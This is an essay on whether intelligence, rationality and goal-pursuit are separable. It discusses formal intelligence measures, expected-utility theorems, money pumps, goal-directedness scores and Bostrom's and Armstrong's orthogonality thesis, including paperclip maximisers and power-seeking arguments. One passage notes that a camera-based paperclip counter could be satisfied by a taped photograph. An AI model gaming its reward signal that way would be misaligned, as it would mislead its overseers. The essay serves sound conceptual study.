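# Can intelligence, rationality and goal-pursuit come apart? The range of possible minds and the place of human minds in it

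## What the three words mean and what it takes to separate them

Intelligence, rationality and the pursuit of goals usually occur together in people, and everyday speech treats them as nearly the same thing. People assume that a smart person reasons well and knows what she wants. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the three are one property or several. The answer affects what anyone can infer about an unfamiliar mind, such as an octopus's or a computer program's, from its skill at solving problems alone.

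A retired mathematics teacher might finish hard logic puzzles faster than anyone in her town and learn Portuguese in a year, yet bet on lottery numbers that have not come up lately because she thinks they are due. She might hope to leave her niece as much as she can, yet keep her savings in an account that pays no interest, even though she knows she would only have to fill in one form to get a better one. Apart from providing for her niece, she might want little more than her garden, the radio and a quiet street. These traits are compatible, and psychologists call the gap between her cleverness and her reasoning dysrationalia.

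*Intelligence*, or capability, here means the capacity to model, predict, learn and solve problems across many settings, whatever that capacity is used for, and the teacher has plenty of it. *Epistemic rationality* means holding beliefs that fit the evidence and each other. Her belief about overdue numbers fails that test because past draws don't affect the next one. *Instrumental rationality* means choosing actions that serve one's goals, given one's beliefs, and she falls short of it by leaving her savings idle. A *final goal* is something she pursues for its own sake and not as a means. Her niece's welfare is probably one, but the form is not.

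*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a goal explains and predicts behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. They work out how a cheese-seeker would behave at every level of competence, assuming as little else about it as possible, and pick the level that best fits the mouse's behaviour. They then compute how much better this model predicts the mouse's moves than random guessing would. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese explains its movements just as well.

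Reaching the maximum on this scale takes very little intelligence. The scale also separates two meanings of "wants little": having few, modest goals and being little guided by the goals one has. The teacher's goals are few and modest, but they may or may not determine how she spends her days. A hermit who wants only silence could be more goal-directed than a banker with forty ambitions.

### Definitions with a goal inside

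Some psychologists define intelligence so that the teacher's savings would count against the teacher's intelligence. Robert Sternberg, for example, calls it skill in achieving whatever you want in life, within your own social setting. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected ten such definitions and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

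They then made the sentence mathematical. An agent is anything that receives signals and sends back actions, and an environment is whatever it deals with. Nobody can explain to a dog, or to an arbitrary machine, what it should aim at, so Legg and Hutter borrow the animal trainer's solution. Along with each observation comes a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much of it as possible. The agent's universal intelligence is then

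$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that turns everything it has observed so far into probabilities for its next action. $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. $K(\mu)$, the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of less than a millionth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue collects a lot of reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else, so it scores below a crude learner that only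 keeps a table of which action brought reward after which observation.

Legg and Hutter base the weighting on Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decision-making but rejects the appeal to Occam. The score also can't be calculated exactly, because no program computes $K$ in general, so Legg and Veness (2011) estimated it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, still describes intelligence in terms of goals and environments but argues that no single non-arbitrary scale can measure performance across them, since an AI system may have superhuman ability in one field and still make blunders that few people would make.

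The reward is the term that matters most for whether intelligence and goals can be separated. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Suppose the coins are biased so that they nearly always show two heads. An ordinary learner eventually notices and switches to "two". Another player works out the bias sooner and more exactly than anyone else but has no interest in money, and it keeps answering "none" and wins almost nothing. Across all environments, a perfect predictor that is indifferent to reward scores near the bottom of the scale, alongside agents that press buttons at random.

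Alexander and Hutter (2021) proved a sharper version in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. They allow both positive and negative rewards, and measure program length on a reference computer that treats the two alike. Every environment then has a counterpart of equal weight in which each reward has the opposite sign. An agent whose actions do not depend on rewards behaves identically in both, so whatever it gains by luck in one it loses in the other, and its intelligence score is exactly 0. The proof uses only the agent's actions, so the result holds even if the agent has a perfect model of the world.

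The cancellation also shows a bias in the formula, which measures only skill at getting reward. A machine that wants paperclips and ignores the reward signal also scores 0, even if it is superb at designing factories and finding ore. If agents were instead scored on how well they acquire something useful for almost any goal, such as energy, the paperclip machine would do well, but the indifferent predictor would still come last. Alexander and Hutter consider a different change, for agents that skilfully collect punishments and so get negative scores. Somebody who answers every question in a true-false test wrongly must know as much as somebody who answers them all correctly, so one might drop the minus sign. Alexander and Hutter regard the score as valid with or without the sign, and the predictor gets 0 either way.

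Legg and Hutter grant that an agent with no objective at all might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they set this case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That is a fair reason for an engineer to lose interest, but it does not show that the case is impossible. The intelligence could also be observed and have practical consequences if someone else read the predictor's forecasts and acted on them.

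In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to be "something like instrumental rationality", by which he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This definition involves goals but doesn't favour any particular one, so the paperclip machine counts as highly intelligent. Bostrom uses the word in this sense in his orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

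Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" in the thesis because some philosophers use it more broadly. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, this man always prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still arrange his dental appointments with perfect skill, and the thesis requires no other kind of intelligence. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on definitions. If rationality includes having sensible ends, a being with absurd ends cannot be fully rational, however able it is. If intelligence is instrumental rationality, the two cannot be separated, and the teacher's savings are a small failure of intelligence. Bostrom does not fully equate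 the two, since he allows in a parenthesis that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domain.

### Definitions that leave the goal out

The mental testing tradition defines intelligence by a list of abilities instead. A statement signed by 52 experts, which Legg and Hutter quote, describes it as a very general capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning quickly. Of these, planning comes closest to having a goal. Legg and Hutter reply that people value these abilities because they help in reaching goals, and that intelligence is the effect of these abilities. This is right as far as it goes, but having an ability is different from using it, and the teacher has every ability the experts list.

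In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by success at tasks. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, an engineer can give a program any level of skill at chess, even if the program can learn nothing else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise unfamiliar tasks for the same number of hours, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, accepts that this efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of it.

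Chollet's formal model does include a goal. In it, a learning system writes small programs, and the task scores them. Chollet assumes that the system has the "goal" (the quotation marks are his) of writing programs that score well, and he does not try to model why it should. The aim comes from whoever sets up the test, and Chollet leaves it to the same person to decide how much each task matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, accordingly finds that under his definition it does not matter whether a system sets its own goals. It adds that he does not say whether performing tasks on request is enough.

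Chollet's paper also introduced a set of puzzles, ARC, and later versions have moved towards testing goals. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents the latest version, a series of small interactive environments, and lists goal-setting among the four abilities it tests, along with exploration, modelling and planning. The test-taker has to work out the objective without instructions. But the designers still decide which outcome counts as a solution, and a system can work out what they decided without wanting anything of its own.

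It may be cleaner to split intelligence into two skills, prediction and steering, as *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* does on the website If Anyone Builds It. Good predictors tend to agree because there is only one reality to predict, while good steerers need not agree because they may have different goals. On this account, the indifferent predictor predicts perfectly but never steers.

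Defining intelligence as capability, whatever its owner uses it for, agrees with the experts' list and with Chollet. But it also makes intelligence and goals independent by definition, so their independence cannot count as a discovery about minds.

### Four senses of "separable"

Two properties are separable if they can vary independently, but "can" has more than one sense. Human height and weight, for example, are separable in some senses and linked in others.

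Two properties are separable by definition if each can be explained without mentioning the other. Height and weight meet this test, since height is a length and weight is a force. Body mass index does not, because its formula contains both. We can settle such questions by reading the definitions, and measurements of people are irrelevant. Theorems belong partly here, since they draw out what definitions and axioms already imply. For example, anyone who accepts Alexander and Hutter's account of agents and rewards must accept their zero, but a reader who thinks the account misdescribes intelligence can accept the proof without drawing any conclusion about intelligence.

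Height and weight are also separable in possibility, within limits. There are tall thin people and short heavy ones, but nobody could be as tall as a door and as light as a cat and survive. A single real case is enough to show that a combination is possible, and the teacher, if she exists, is one. Showing that a combination is impossible takes an argument or a proof, however many cases there are of two properties going together. A combination can also be logically possible but impossible in practice. Legg and Hutter can define the agent that gets the highest score on their formula, which they call AIXI, and prove theorems about it, but no computer could run it. Bostrom warns that his thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal.

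Height and weight are not separable in the statistical sense, because taller people are heavier on average, so knowing a person's height helps in guessing their weight. The evidence for such claims comes from samples of people, animals or AI models, and a correlation describes the population that was sampled. The correlation between height and weight is different among adults of one sex and age than in a crowd that includes infants. Claims about "most possible minds" are also statistical in form, but nobody can sample the set of all minds that could exist, and any average over that set depends on how much each mind counts.

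The remaining sense concerns whether a given process produces two properties together. Childhood growth adds both height and weight, while overeating in middle age adds only weight. Finding out whether a process links two properties requires running it repeatedly and changing one thing at a time. Experimenters can do this with the training of AI models, but with evolution they mostly have to compare lineages that already exist or have died out. Bostrom's contrast between aliens and machines is based on the processes that produce them. He would not be surprised if an intelligent alien cared about food, injury and its offspring, because evolution presumably made it, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of them. If he is right, a link between intelligence and motives that holds in every species on Earth may be evidence about evolution but only very weak evidence about software.

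## Theorems about choice: does being rational require having a goal?

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect any sufficiently rational agent to behave as though it had a goal, however it was made. Their argument starts from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, meaning options with known chances of known outcomes. A ticket with a 30 per cent chance of winning a week in Lisbon is a lottery, and so is a guaranteed gift of a radio.

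### What the theorem delivers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern put four axioms on an agent's preferences. Completeness requires that, for every pair of lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it also likes X at least as much as Z. Independence requires that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, since Z is equally likely in both. The same holds at any other odds. Continuity rules out outcomes of infinite importance. It requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

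The theorem is that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if they follow the expected value of some utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. In symbols, the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

$$\sum_{o} p_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_{o} p_Y(o)\,u(o)$$

where $p_X(o)$ is the chance of outcome $o$ in lottery X and $u(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

If the retired teacher met the four conditions, anyone could work out her utilities by offering her trades. Suppose she prefers a week in Lisbon to a new radio, and the radio to nothing. We give Lisbon a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. We then offer to exchange the radio for a ticket with some chance of winning the Lisbon trip, and raise that chance until she doesn't mind which she has. If she reaches that point at 30 per cent, the radio's utility is 0.3. We can then use the theorem to predict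 her choices between new options. For example, she should prefer an even chance of the radio, worth 0.15, to a 10 per cent chance of Lisbon, worth 0.10. She doesn't need to do any arithmetic herself. The numbers only summarise her preferences, and would do so equally well if they were all doubled.

None of the four conditions requires an agent to want anything. Suppose the perfect predictor that is indifferent to reward is also indifferent to everything else. It regards all lotteries as equally good, so its preferences are complete and transitive. It also satisfies independence and continuity, because these apply only where an agent strictly prefers one thing to another, which it never does. Its utility function gives every outcome the same number. The predictor is therefore fully rational by the theorem's standard, even though it has no goal.

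### A money pump with prices

The theorem also gives no reason to obey the axioms. The usual argument for obeying them is that people who break them can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates this with a story set in 1955. A new recruit to a university holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, to A because it pays a lot more. She prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers A to B for the same reason.

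The dean knows this and charges $20 for each exchange. She pays $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She is back with her first contract and has lost $60, and the dean is ready to go round again. She wanted every one of those trades when she made it. The trouble is that her preferences run in a circle, which breaks transitivity. (Circles are no rarity in principle: preferences drawn at random over many items nearly always contain one, according to *Most Minds are Irrational*.)

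A recruit who knows all the offers in advance can avoid this loss by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last choice back to the first. She can see that if she ever holds B, she will pay to swap it for A. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave her holding A and $60 poorer, and she would rather keep C. So she pays $20 for C and refuses the second trade.

Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that backward induction no longer helps. The dean first offers to let her keep A, and to make no more offers, for $20. If she declines, he will offer her B for nothing, and if she declines that too, he will offer her C for nothing. By declining all three she would keep A and pay nothing. But she knows she would accept the last offer, since she prefers C to A. At the second offer, then, she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So she is now choosing between B and A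 less $20, and because she still prefers A, she pays $20 to keep a contract she already had. If small bonuses added to every option leave her preferences unchanged, a longer version of the scheme costs her more than $1,000,000.

The argument works only under certain assumptions. The recruit must know the whole set-up, because even a rational person can lose to someone better informed. Her preferences must stay fixed while she trades, and she must be willing to pay some sum, however small, for each improvement. She must also choose by considering only the options still open to her, not those she has turned down, a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Finally, contract A must be the same thing to her at the end as at the beginning. If she prefers "A after a tour of the alternatives" to plain A, her payments may have bought her something she values.

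These assumptions may be reasonable, but they mean the conclusion is not a theorem. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examines the results that writers on AI have cited to show that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk a needless loss, and finds that none proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. The "Dutch book" results show that somebody whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that do worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson himself claims compelling money pumps for three of the four axioms, and only something close to one for the fourth, continuity.

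### Whether coherence predicts anything

Even without a theorem, an argument from selection pressure could succeed. If a training process or a market penalises agents that throw money away, the agents that remain may increasingly resemble expected utility maximisers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, attributes an argument of this kind to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and is sceptical of it. In his own model, Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but he treats this as an account of what instrumental rationality is. He points out that the assumption is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, so it does not determine the agent's final goals.

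Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, makes the more radical objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021) restates this objection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* before answering it. Suppose a creature only twitches on the ground. We could list what it does in every possible situation, where a situation includes the whole history of the world so far, and give utility 1 to doing exactly what is on the list and 0 to doing anything else. The creature then maximises utility perfectly. The recruit's choices can be defended in the same way, because she may have wanted the history in which she visits the dean, pays him $60 and leaves with her old contract. Grace gives an ordinary case of the same form. A traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The airline would be wrong to claim that it had money-pumped her, because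 she wanted the trip.

If every possible behaviour fits the description "maximises expected utility", the description alone predicts nothing. It gains content when we restrict what utility may depend on. If only the final contract and the final bank balance count, the recruit's three trades are indefensible. But that restriction requires an assumption we can't derive from the theorem, namely that she cares about results. Caring about results is most of what people mean by having a goal.

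Grace accepts that the twitching creature is possible but thinks we can still learn something about an agent's behaviour from its coherence. On her view, Shah's construction shows only that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour. It may still make some behaviours much more likely than others. She also argues that coherence depends on the preferences an agent really has, not on those an observer could invent to make its behaviour look coherent. For example, suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the afternoon, while the other is stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The two cars look alike from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

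Her software example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to $5 a week, then to $7 for a version with morning classes, then to a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more access than $5 would have bought. If the assistant enjoys agreeing to things, it has made no mistake. But if it wants its user to have both a good membership and money, and merely weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change by its own standards.

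Grace guesses that an incoherent creature would change into something similar but less conflicted. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a value such as twelve. It is much less likely to develop a passion for one exact sequence of red and blue balls, or for riding a dolphin. It will also pursue balls more effectively once it stops wasting effort on conflicting aims. So correction for coherence should, on average, make agents more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. Grace makes an exception for a creature that consistently values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Like Parfit's man with his Tuesday pains, that creature is odd but coherent, so it has no internal pressure to change.

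This answers Shah only if he meant that coherence has no bearing on what agents are likely to do. Grace agrees with him that a coherent agent without goals is possible. Her own claim is about what processes of correction tend to produce, and she supports it with plausible stories rather than measurements. She acknowledges this, and points out that the force has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. One of her examples is a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each option, so anyone with both preferences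 violates independence. Many people who understand this still hold both preferences.

The pressure to become more coherent also has no effect on a system without conflicting preferences, such as the indifferent predictor. Its makers might change it because its indifference is inconvenient to them, and Grace allows for a force of that kind, but the goal would then come from the makers.

### Preferences with gaps

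Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It looks like the most innocent of the axioms but turns out to be the easiest to give up. Thornley imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album who prefers neither. If she were indifferent, as most people would be between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to one option would make her prefer it. But she may be just as undecided when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap (some philosophers would call the egg and the album "on a par"). She will have to pick one, but her choice doesn't show that she ranks the two as equal. Her preferences violate completeness, so no single utility function can represent them.

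The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such a person, which Gustafsson also discusses. The egg's owner knows in advance that she will be offered the album for her egg and, if she accepts, the chance to swap back for a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she might make both and end up paying a dollar for her own egg. This pump differs importantly from the dean's because she can refuse either swap without going against any preference, whereas the recruit's preferences compelled each step.

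Thornley gives her a policy that prevents the loss, which is never to choose an option strictly worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she may keep the album but may not accept the egg less a dollar. He then shows that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows the offers and can reason backwards. Suppose she turned down A, and the policy then forbade her to take B, because B is worse than A, and left her only C, which she likes even less than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. She would have foreseen that declining A could lead only to something worse, so she would not have declined it.

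The policy violates decision-tree separability, because what the owner may choose at the second offer depends on what she gave up at the first. Two people with identical preferences and options could therefore have to choose differently because of their pasts. Gustafsson assumes separability through most of his book and defends it at the end. I think most readers will be less sure that a rational agent must ignore forgone options than that paying $60 for nothing is wrong, since remembering what one has turned down is hardly a sign of confusion. The policy also requires foresight. In the discussion of *Why not subagents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a defender of a similar rule concedes that the agent must recognise which sequences of trades are available, and that real agents will sometimes be too short-sighted to do so.

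If the policy is acceptable, much of the case for expected utility fails along with the case for completeness, because Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume that preferences are complete. The egg's owner wants the egg, the album and her dollar, and can pursue all of them sensibly, but she has no utility function. The indifferent predictor has a utility function but wants nothing. An agent can therefore have goals without having a utility function, or the reverse.

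### How much a goal explains

Since some utility function fits any behaviour, a useful measure has to ask how well a particular goal predicts what an agent does. This is the idea behind the scores that MacDermott and colleagues gave to the mouse and its cheese. For a single choice among $n$ options, their measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) \;=\; \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \;-\; \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

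Here $\pi$ is the agent's actual behaviour, $s$ is the situation it faces and $d$ is what it does. $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour of a model agent that pursues the goal $U$ with competence $\beta$. This model agent takes each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{expected utility}}$. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best option more reliably. Of all the behaviours that achieve a given level of success, $\pi_\beta$ is the most random (it has maximum entropy).

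Suppose that the teacher passes two bakeries on her way home, and that the cheaper of the two changes unpredictably from day to day. She buys from the cheaper one on 90 per cent of days. How well does the goal of saving money predict this? A guesser who knows nothing gives each bakery a probability of one half, and scores $\log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} = -1$ every day. The best-fitting model gives the cheaper bakery a probability of 0.9, and its average score is

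$$0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx -0.47$$

The goal therefore improves the prediction by about 0.53 bits per choice, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss and the most that any two-way choice can provide. (The mouse's scores used natural logarithms, in which one bit is about 0.69.) A model that gave her a 99 per cent chance of finding the cheaper bakery would gain only 0.32 bits, because its score would fall sharply each day she went to the more expensive one.

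Over 20 days, with 18 visits to the cheaper bakery, the gain adds up to 10.6 bits of evidence. Her record is therefore about 1,570 times as probable under the money-saver model as under random choice.

Shah's twitching creature would get the maximum score if the "goal" could be about its own twitches. The measure avoids this by letting the investigator choose what the goal must be about, such as the position of the cheese or the money left at the end of the week, and exclude the agent's own actions. If the twitches make no difference to the cheese, the creature's score for cheese is 0. MacDermott and colleagues also mention penalising complicated utility functions, and one that lists the right twitch for every possible history is about as complicated as a utility function can be. Because the text a language model produces is its own action, they think measuring how goal-directed the model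 is towards that text would reveal little.

Their experiments show that success does not guarantee a high score. In a small simulated world, an agent had to cross a grid to a target while avoiding a cliff, and wind sometimes blew it off course. As the researchers made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards 0. They then enlarged the target and tested agents that behaved perfectly. The score for reaching the target fell as the target grew, because more ways of behaving would have reached it, so reaching it was weaker evidence of trying. But when an algorithm searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agents were heading for the nearest part of the target and that narrower goal predicted their moves well.

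A high score does not identify a final goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices can affect an end only through certain means, the agent scores at least as high for the means as for the end. If the teacher's choice of bakery can affect her niece's inheritance only through her own bank balance, she will score at least as high for increasing the balance as for increasing the inheritance. The score also cannot distinguish between goals that always coincide in the observed cases. If the cheaper bakery had always been on the left, "save money" and "turn left" would have predicted her choices equally well, and we could have told them apart only if prices had changed.

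*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because so much depends on what the investigator chooses to look at. The paper finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and demarcation problems in attempts to find goals in a model's internal states. The objection is sound against anyone who wants a single number for how goal-directed an agent is, whatever the investigator looks at. It has less force against a narrower question. Two investigators who agree on the choices, the circumstances and the candidate goal will calculate the same 0.53 bits for the teacher and her bread.

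## Can an intelligence be built around any goal, or none?

A conventional chess program shows on a small scale how someone can use a skill for the opposite goal. To choose a move, the program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on as far ahead as time permits. It then scores the position at the end of each line. Checkmating the opponent gets a huge positive score and being checkmated a huge negative one, while an unfinished position gets an estimate based largely on the pieces each side has left. The program works backwards from these scores, assuming that it will choose the highest at its own turns and the opponent will choose the lowest, and plays the move that comes out best.

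If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the scoring rule, the program plays to get itself checkmated. The code that lists legal moves stays the same, as does the code that works backwards, and the program looks just as far ahead. If it can force a reluctant opponent to checkmate it within that distance, it finds the way as surely as it would have found a forced win. (Chess composers set puzzles of this kind and call them selfmates.)

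The reversed program plays its new game badly except when it can see a forced ending, because its estimates of unfinished positions are based on what helps to win. A queen counts for about nine pawns, so with the sign reversed the program gives its own queen away, even though the queen would have been its best piece for forcing a reluctant opponent to checkmate it. The program's opening book, a stored list of first moves that have worked well for winners, is no use either. Newer programs replace the handwritten estimate with a neural network, but that doesn't carry over any better. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned to judge positions from games against itself in which both sides played to win. DeepMind could, however, repeat the training with every result reversed, because the learning method, unlike what AlphaZero learned, doesn't depend on the goal.

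### The thesis and its exceptions

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis argue in much the same way about minds with far more general abilities, by describing a mind that would have the disputed combination of intelligence and goal. Bostrom imagines machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser, which Tarsney traces to a 2003 paper by Bostrom, became the stock example. Paperclips stand for anything that no human would want in bulk for its own sake.

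Bostrom's thesis covers only "more or less" every combination of intelligence and final goal, because he recognizes some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for complex motives. A motive counts as a system's own only if it is connected to the system's decisions, which takes processing power. A mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

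The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, grants that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. One of his counterexamples uses a result of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how to construct, for any consistent reasoning system above a certain strength, a statement that the system cannot prove. An agent might want to prove the statement constructed for the more intelligent being it could become. If it became that being, it would be unable to prove the statement. Armstrong excludes from the thesis all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, including the wish to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. He also excludes goals that are too unwieldy to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. He doesn't exclude impossible goals. An agent that sets out to refute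 a basic rule of logic will soon work out that it has to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

These exceptions don't show that intelligence rules out trivial or cruel goals. They concern how a goal fits the mind that has it. A wish for paperclips is short, easy to consult and unrelated to anyone's intelligence, so the exceptions don't exclude it.

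Bostrom also draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a mind could learn any number of facts without acquiring a new final goal. But Bostrom doesn't want the thesis to depend on Hume. He suggests that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. It might even have a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires. The thesis could therefore hold even if Hume was wrong, but each suggestion still needs an argument that such an agent could exist.

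### Armstrong's argument, from AIXI to superintelligence

Armstrong gives arguments of that kind for a narrower thesis, that for more or less every feasible goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal can exist. He only needs to show this for high intelligence, because it is always possible to make an agent less intelligent. By his informal test, an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has making ice cream as one of its goals.

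He begins with AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest score on Legg and Hutter's scale. In outline, AIXI follows the plan $\pi$ for which this sum is largest:

$$\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R(q,\pi)$$

Here $q$ ranges over all the programs that would have produced exactly what AIXI has observed so far, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits. $R(q,\pi)$ is the total reward AIXI would collect if $q$ described the real world and it followed $\pi$. The factor $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight AIXI gives each program, so it is part of AIXI's beliefs. The goal appears only in $R$. Armstrong points out that we can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, so we can replace $R$ with, for example, a count of paperclips without changing the beliefs.

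Suppose only two programs fit the observations so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter gets four times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent. If the shorter program is right, pressing the left button produces 3 paperclips and pressing the right button produces none. If the longer one is right, the left button produces none and the right button produces 8. Pressing left will produce $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$ paperclips on average and pressing right $0.2 \times 8 = 1.6$, so an AIXI that maximises paperclips presses left and one that minimises them presses right. Both give the shorter program a probability of 80 per cent, at least until they see what their different buttons do.

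Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online article setting out Yudkowsky's version of the thesis, mentions a limit on this kind of replacement. AIXI-tl, a computable version of AIXI, can only have goals that are direct functions of its own sensory data, and it would be hard to adapt the design to pursue a goal about the outside world, such as making large diamonds. An AIXI that counted paperclips through a camera would score just as well with a photograph of paperclips taped over the lens. So the example covers every goal about what the agent will observe, but not goals about the world itself.

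No computer could run AIXI, and its computable versions need absurd amounts of computing. Armstrong therefore asks us to imagine an agent with AIXI's resources designing a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve the agent's goal there. If this impossible designer could succeed, the machine is possible. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible for some goal, he argues, must also hold that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive could not design one, and that no course of training or evolution could produce one. They must even hold that the society could not achieve the goal by its own efforts. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature.

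Armstrong then considers what people could build, assuming they can build a machine as capable as an average human. In some designs, programmers write in a utility function and the rest of the machine maximises it, so they could write in a different one instead. Neural networks, evolved programs and human beings have no separately written goal, so Armstrong looks for arguments that don't depend on one. One is that a digital copy of a person's brain would presumably have that person's goals, so machines could have any goal that an individual human has ever had, including those of saints and serial killers.

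People pursue a much wider range of things as means than as ends. A man with a gun to his head will fill in forms, walk dogs or solve equations with great care, though the gun has not changed his intelligence. Armstrong proposes a program that combines the roles of gunman and victim. One component is as capable as a human, cares above all about its survival, and does the work. The other, which can be quite dim, checks whether paperclips are piling up and erases the first if they are not. Seen from outside, the program as a whole pursues paperclips.

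This construction passes Armstrong's test for having a goal, as does a society that makes paperclips under threat. But it is a poor example of a *final* goal, because the clever component makes paperclips only as a means to survive. Armstrong replies that a human-like component would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors, but this is a guess about psychology. The construction still shows that human-level ability can serve almost any purpose, which is enough for someone who only wants to know what the machine will do.

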